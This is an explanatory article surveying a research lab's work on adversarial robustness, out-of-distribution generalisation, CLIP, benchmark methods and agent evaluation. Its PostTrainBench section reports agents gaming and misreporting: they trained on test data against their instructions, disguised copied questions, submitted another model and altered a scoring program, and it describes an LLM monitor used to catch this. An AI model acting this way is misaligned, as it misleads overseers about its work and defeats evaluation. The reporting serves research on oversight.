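Unlike corruptions, which are accidental, adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. Researchers test a defence by running an attack, a program that searches for such a change. A failed search proves little, because a better one may succeed. Many early defences made the search harder without making the network's answers more stable, so they looked strong against weak attacks. Rusak and colleagues mention one of these, adversarial logit pairing, which others later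 found did not increase adversarial robustness.

In 2017, Jonas Rauber, Brendel and Bethge released Foolbox, a software library that lets researchers run many attacks on the same model and compare the results. Brendel, Bethge and others organised the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, in which entrants built attacks to beat other entrants' defences.

Training on adversarial examples can protect against them, but it does not make a network robust in general. In one of Rusak and colleagues' comparisons, a ResNet-50 trained this way scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for one without adversarial training.

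In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge (2019) described networks that give the same answer even after an image is changed to show a different object, because they ignore features that distinguish the two objects. This failure, called excessive invariance, is the opposite of the usual adversarial example, where the answer changes although the object stays the same. They traced it partly to the cross-entropy loss, which also encourages shortcuts.

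### People and machines in 2021

The 2020 article on shortcuts expressed doubt that more data alone would remove them. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 out-of-distribution datasets, in 85,120 trials. Bethge was again a joint senior author. Five datasets used sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylised images and cue-conflict images, and the other twelve used distortions like those in the 2018 study.

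Training set size affected accuracy more than architecture did, and the best models now beat people. But the people had only 200 milliseconds per picture and might have done better with more time.

The researchers also asked whether models and people fail on the same pictures. Simple agreement is misleading here. If two observers are each right 95% of the time, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pictures. Error consistency corrects for this:

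κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.21 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.28 |
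| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.17 |

The models in the first two rows have the same architecture. Training on far more data raised accuracy by almost 12 points but hardly changed error consistency. CLIP had the highest consistency of all 52 models, though this was still well below the consistency between two people. These figures are averages across datasets. On five of the datasets, including sketches and silhouettes, more accurate models also made more human-like errors, but on the other twelve they did not.

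Models agreed much more with one another. On sketches, error consistency was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but only 0.44 between a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs and one trained on stylised photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures find the same shortcuts. The evidence is uneven, since the gap was much smaller on silhouettes, at 0.71 versus 0.67.

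*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses about 83,000 trials from the 2018 human data to compare which categories people and networks mistake for one another.

### Has CLIP already met the test?

CLIP's training images come from the web, which contains many sketches, so a test on sketches may not be o.o.d. for CLIP. In two studies, Bethge and his colleagues examined how much of CLIP's success this explains by retraining CLIP on parts of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

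In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched CLIP's training data, LAION, for close matches to the test images. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches with no similar image in the training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This was only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the training data. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was even more similar. This made the test images as unfamiliar to CLIP as they are to a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell only slightly, so close matches could not be the main explanation for CLIP's performance.

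But removing copies of the test sketches leaves all the other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore separated images by style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition (a drawing, painting or graphic with simplified texture) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated collection and at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the training set from the 2023 study, or about 12 million pictures.

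When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did clearly worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of o.o.d. generalisation. That is strong wording, because they also found that training on one style helps somewhat with the other. The study also covers only the change from photographs to renditions, so it does not explain CLIP's good results on artificial distortions that are probably rare on the web.

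*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), by Vishaal Udandarao, Bethge and others, turns from style to content. "Zero-shot" here means that a model classifies pictures without further training on the task. The researchers counted how often each concept appeared in the training images and captions, and compared the counts with performance on tests that included 17 classification datasets. The relationship was roughly

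accuracy ≈ a + b · log(frequency)

so each equal gain in accuracy needs several times as many examples as the last. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a rare bird adds ten points, the next ten points take another 90,000 pictures and the ten after that another 900,000.

The three results are compatible. CLIP does not need a near-copy of the test picture, but it benefits greatly from other pictures in the same style and from many examples of the same concept. The 2020 claim therefore holds for data that only repeat what a model already has. More varied data do raise accuracy, which helps people who use the model. But this gain is weaker evidence that the model has learned a rule that works under new conditions, because its training data already included some of those conditions.

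### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also depend on what their training data covers, but in a more complicated way. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines what people leave out of captions. The word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions, while the language needed to learn temporal reasoning occurs in 0.2%. Temporal language is also harder to generalize from. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can apply "black" to an object it has rarely seen in that colour. But "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", so a model learns little about one from examples of the other.

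Coverage also matters at each stage of training. Many of these models join a vision network to a language model through a small adapter. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes experiments that left chosen concepts, such as zebras, out of the adapter's training. The combined model failed to recognise zebras, even though the vision network and the language model had each learned the concept. The researchers used a vision network trained only on images, because CLIP, the usual choice, has already learned to connect images with words.

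O.o.d. tests have also become harder to build. *OODBench* (2026) argues that researchers can no longer define one by picking categories missing from the training data, since web-scale data blur the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. Specialised material is one possible source of such tests. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview, models that do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts or screenshots, and rewording a question can also change their responses.

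### When generalisation is provable

Bethge and his collaborators have also looked for conditions that guarantee a model will recover the hidden factors that determine a picture, such as an object's position and colour. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) studied training that makes a model's representations of matching pictures similar and those of other pictures different. They assumed that hidden factors determine each picture and that no two settings of the factors give the same picture. If the factors also follow certain distributions, a model that minimises the loss perfectly on unlimited data recovers them, up to a rotation or reflection.

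In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) asked when a model can handle new combinations of known parts. It can if it combines the parts by the same rule that produced the data, and if training covers every state of each part and enough combinations to reveal what each part contributes. For example, the model may need to see every shape and every colour in training, but not every shape in every colour. "Black" comes close to meeting these conditions, but "before" does not.

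## Testing language models and agents

Like CLIP, language models learn largely from the web, so a test may be more familiar to them than its designers intended. Since 2024, Bethge's group has published a series of papers on how to test language models. Some cover agents, which are language models that run programs and use other tools to carry out a task.

### Why fixed benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. Researchers run each new model on the same questions and keep the changes that raise the score, so over the years they tune their models to the quirks of those questions. In *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) point out that this tuning leads to more tuning, because a new method has to compete with older ones that have already been tuned for years.

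A benchmark also tests only what its makers thought to include. For example, a high score on school arithmetic is no evidence that a model knows immunology. Lucas Theis, Aäron van den Oord and Bethge raised a related concern in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), arguing that an image generator can do well on one common measure and badly on another.

The group's alternative is open-ended evaluation, which uses a growing pool of examples that anyone can search for the ability they care about. Such a pool is expensive to run, and its results are hard to compare.

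### Estimating a score from a few examples

Prabhu and colleagues, with Bethge as a joint supervisor, dealt with the cost. They built two pools of test images, one with 1.69 million and one with 1.98 million. Running about 31,000 image classifiers on everything would have taken 180 days on one GPU, the kind of processor that runs neural networks. Their method, Sort & Search, borrows from computerised exams that choose questions to suit the candidate:

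1. Take the results of models that have already run on the whole pool.
2. Sort the images from easiest to hardest by how many of those models got them right.
3. Run the new model on a small number of images spaced evenly along this order.
4. Find the cut that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Predict that it would get every easier image right and every harder image wrong.

Suppose the new model is tested on ten images and gets numbers 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 right. A cut after the sixth image leaves two exceptions, the second and the ninth, and any other cut leaves more. The program therefore predicts that the model would get the easiest 60% of the pool right.

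With about 2,000 images per model, the whole evaluation took 5 GPU hours. The researchers also used the same method to place a new image in the order of difficulty, and needed to run only 64 of the 31,250 models in the larger collection.

Prabhu and colleagues checked the predictions image by image, because a method can get a model's overall accuracy right while being wrong about every image. With 100 test images, 15–17% of the predictions were wrong. Testing more than about 1,000 images brought almost no further improvement. The remaining errors arose because the method assumes that the same images are hard for all models. This is roughly true, since results were positively correlated for every pair of the 167 ImageNet models they compared. But the method will be least accurate for models with unusual strengths and weaknesses, the ones researchers would particularly want to notice. The experiments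 covered only image classifiers.

### Merging results that do not match

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, extended the idea to language models and vision-language models. The project was first called Infinity-Benchmarks, and Bethge Lab's list of papers, *Open-ended model evaluation & benchmarking*, still uses that name. Existing test results come as right-or-wrong marks, numerical scores, or records of which of two answers a person preferred, and no one has run every model on every example.

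ONEBench turns the results for each example into a ranking of the models that attempted it. It then combines these rankings as if the examples were voters and the models were candidates. The combining step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which assigns each AI model a strength γ. For three models, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

P(A, B, C) = γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B + γ_C) × γ_B/(γ_B + γ_C)

If the strengths are 6, 3 and 1, this probability is 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45. The program searches for the strengths that make the observed rankings most probable. It can compare two models that share no examples, as long as a chain of comparisons with other models connects them.

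Someone looking for a model to help with antibody experiments can search for "immunology" and get a ranking based only on matching examples. These rankings differ from the overall ranking. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree and equals 1 when their order is identical. Rankings from 1,000 examples on one topic had an average τ of 0.83 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.93 for rankings from 1,000 random examples.

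Ghosh and colleagues tested the method by trying to reproduce four existing leaderboards. The τ ranged from 0.99 on one language-model leaderboard to 0.64 on a vision-language one, and the method beat two others based on chess ratings on all four. It still worked well after they removed 95% of the measurements. But they had to treat the leaderboards' average scores as the truth, and those averages are what ONEBench is meant to replace. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a conventional ranking from far less data, but not that the ranking is right.

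There are several ways in which such a ranking can mislead:

- It discards margins. A model that is slightly better on most examples can finish above one that is far better on the rest, and first place does not mean that a model is good enough to use.
- It gives each model a single strength across all the chosen examples. If A beats B on algebra and B beats C on law, A may finish above C although nobody has compared them on either subject.
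- Every example has equal weight, so a subject with many examples counts for more unless the user filters the pool.
- The final order can contradict the majority. Most examples may favour A over B while the ranking puts B first.

### Gains that disappear on a second test

By 2025, many groups were announcing better ways to train language models to reason through mathematics problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked these claims, with Bethge as one of two senior advisers. A popular test was AIME 2024, an American competition exam with only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points to a model's score.

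Language models choose their words partly at random, and a number called the random seed fixes those choices. When the researchers ran nine models 20 times each with different seeds, the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Another model scored 22.2% with one piece of testing software and 17.7% with a different one. Many of the announced gains were no larger than these differences.

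They then retested the models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on the small exams. The table shows three starting models and some models that other groups had trained from them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on worked solutions.

| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
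| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Starting model | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Starting model | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5% | 26.0% |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but the gain disappeared here. DeepScaleR's gain was real and carried over to the newer exam. LIMR gained ten points on the 2024 exam and nothing on the 2025 one, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older test. That is plausible, but the 2025 exam is also harder, and a small model may have been able to answer few of its questions. LIMR kept large gains on other tests, including a rise from 17.3% to 34.9% on Minerva.

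Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalised better than reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't quite even, because OpenThinker learned from solutions written by a much stronger model. It also covers only small models from early 2025. Their advice to run small benchmarks at least ten times has held up better, though repeating a 30-question test doesn't add new questions.

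### Judges that favour similar models

Essays and explanations are harder to check against an answer key than mathematics answers, so developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another. Researchers already knew that such judges favour their own answers, and they usually picked a different model as the judge to avoid this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a different model is enough. Bethge gave feedback and advice on the work.

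They started from error consistency, the measure that the 2021 study used to compare people's mistakes with those of image classifiers. That measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. Their version, CAPA, compares the probabilities that two models give to each option. If one model gives option A 80% and option B 20%, and another gives them 70% and 30%, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. CAPA averages this over all questions and then corrects for chance, as error consistency does.

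In the experiment, 39 models answered 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple choice, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%.

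Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the judge's marks was 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A likely reason for the remaining correlation is that a judge that has learned the same falsehood as the model will accept a wrong answer based on it. The study does not prove this, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

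Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less as models improve. When the researchers trained a stronger model on a weaker one's labels, it gained more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand.

### An agent that trains a model

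*CiteME* (2024), an early agent test from the group, tested whether models could find the paper behind a scientific claim. The models of that time could not do it reliably. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a much larger task, doing part of the work of an AI researcher. Bethge was one of its seven authors, who came from several Tübingen institutes and a company called Thoughtful Lab.

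The agents were tested on post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to continue text, into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small base model, one GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark as far as possible. It got no starter code or training data and had to choose its own method. The test used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, programming, software tool use, creative writing and health advice. Agents were told not to train on the test questions, change the scoring program or start from any other model.

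| Model tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, no examples in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Base models, a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official versions from the models' developers | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training had brought smaller gains. The second row matters for interpreting the third because base models often fail by putting an answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% mainly by teaching models to format answers and follow instructions, and thought getting close to 50% would need more advanced methods.

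On narrow tasks, models trained by the agents sometimes beat the official versions. One agent trained a Gemma model specifically for a test of using software tools, and the model scored 89%. Google's version, which was trained for many purposes, scored 67%.

### Reward hacking

Some agents raised the score by breaking the rules, which is a form of reward hacking. A separate language model inspected the code from each run, and any flagged run received only the base model's score. In a later batch of agents, it raised 23 flags across five agents for contamination, which means using test material in training. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 flags in 84 runs. The inspecting model can miss violations and can flag runs that followed the rules, so these counts are approximate.

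Most commonly, agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into material that they labelled as synthetic, or wrote close imitations of questions the model had failed. One agent gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. In an earlier round with simpler instructions, an agent had altered the scoring program.

This resembles shortcut learning, because in both cases a model can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. A classifier may label cows by the grass around them, and a language model may have memorised the test. But the agents had written instructions prohibiting what they did, whereas nobody tells the classifier to ignore the grass. More varied data can remove a shortcut, but stating a rule more clearly may not be enough to stop an agent that has already been given it. Restricting the agent's access to test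 data and checking its work are more direct remedies.

Not every flag is evidence of a deliberate breach. The test data for one benchmark were stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to recognise them as test data. In another run, the same agent noted that it must not use a paid service to generate training data, then did so more than four hours later. By then, the instruction was probably no longer in the text the agent could process. Morgan's rule, which the group had applied to image classifiers, is to prefer such simple explanations where they fit. They fit less well when Opus 4.6 kept the test problems but renamed the functions in them, which Rank and colleagues describe as an attempt to obscure the copying.

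Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their evidence is mixed. The best agent had the most flags, while the second-best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 21.6% and had none.

### Scores in late 2026

Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 39.02% for a system of cooperating agents and 36.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol working alone. The official models remain at 51.1%. These figures are averages across the four base models, and an appendix lists the results for each one.

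*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyzed 1,338 runs and found that agents reliably carried out the whole process and improved the base model on every benchmark, so poor execution was no longer the main limit. TrainExplorer's designers think the main limit is now the choice of method, because agents tend to keep adjusting whatever they tried first. Their system starts by listing options from a library of over 300 papers, then changes one part of the training at a time. It switched to a different training strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code scored 31.70% with the same underlying model, GLM-5.2.

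Smaller models can also learn the task. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports scores of 29.95 for an open model trained on records of such work and 29.52 for GLM-5.2.

Here too, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one system is better, especially if the figures come from different papers. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 20.2 in the original study, 19.00 in the TrainExplorer comparison and 26.21 in the RSI-Dojo one. The rise from 23 to 39 is much larger than these discrepancies and goes beyond the range that Rank and colleagues attributed mainly to fixing the format.

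### The lab's current work and AI risk

Bethge Lab now describes its subject as continual self-improvement, meaning agents that keep learning and getting better as people use them. Such agents are harder to evaluate, since a test before release cannot cover what they learn afterwards. The lab works with Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to bring frontier AI to universities.

In the lab's joint paper, Rank and colleagues also warn that agents may catch up with official post-training sooner than expected, and that even partial automation of AI research could speed up progress in particular areas. They want strong oversight in place before agents can do the whole job. They also propose testing whether agents obey safety rules while training other models, for example by checking whether the agents would insert hidden behaviour or evade monitoring.

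Seven authors share these views, and the lab's home page does not discuss AI risk, so neither source establishes Bethge's personal position on it.
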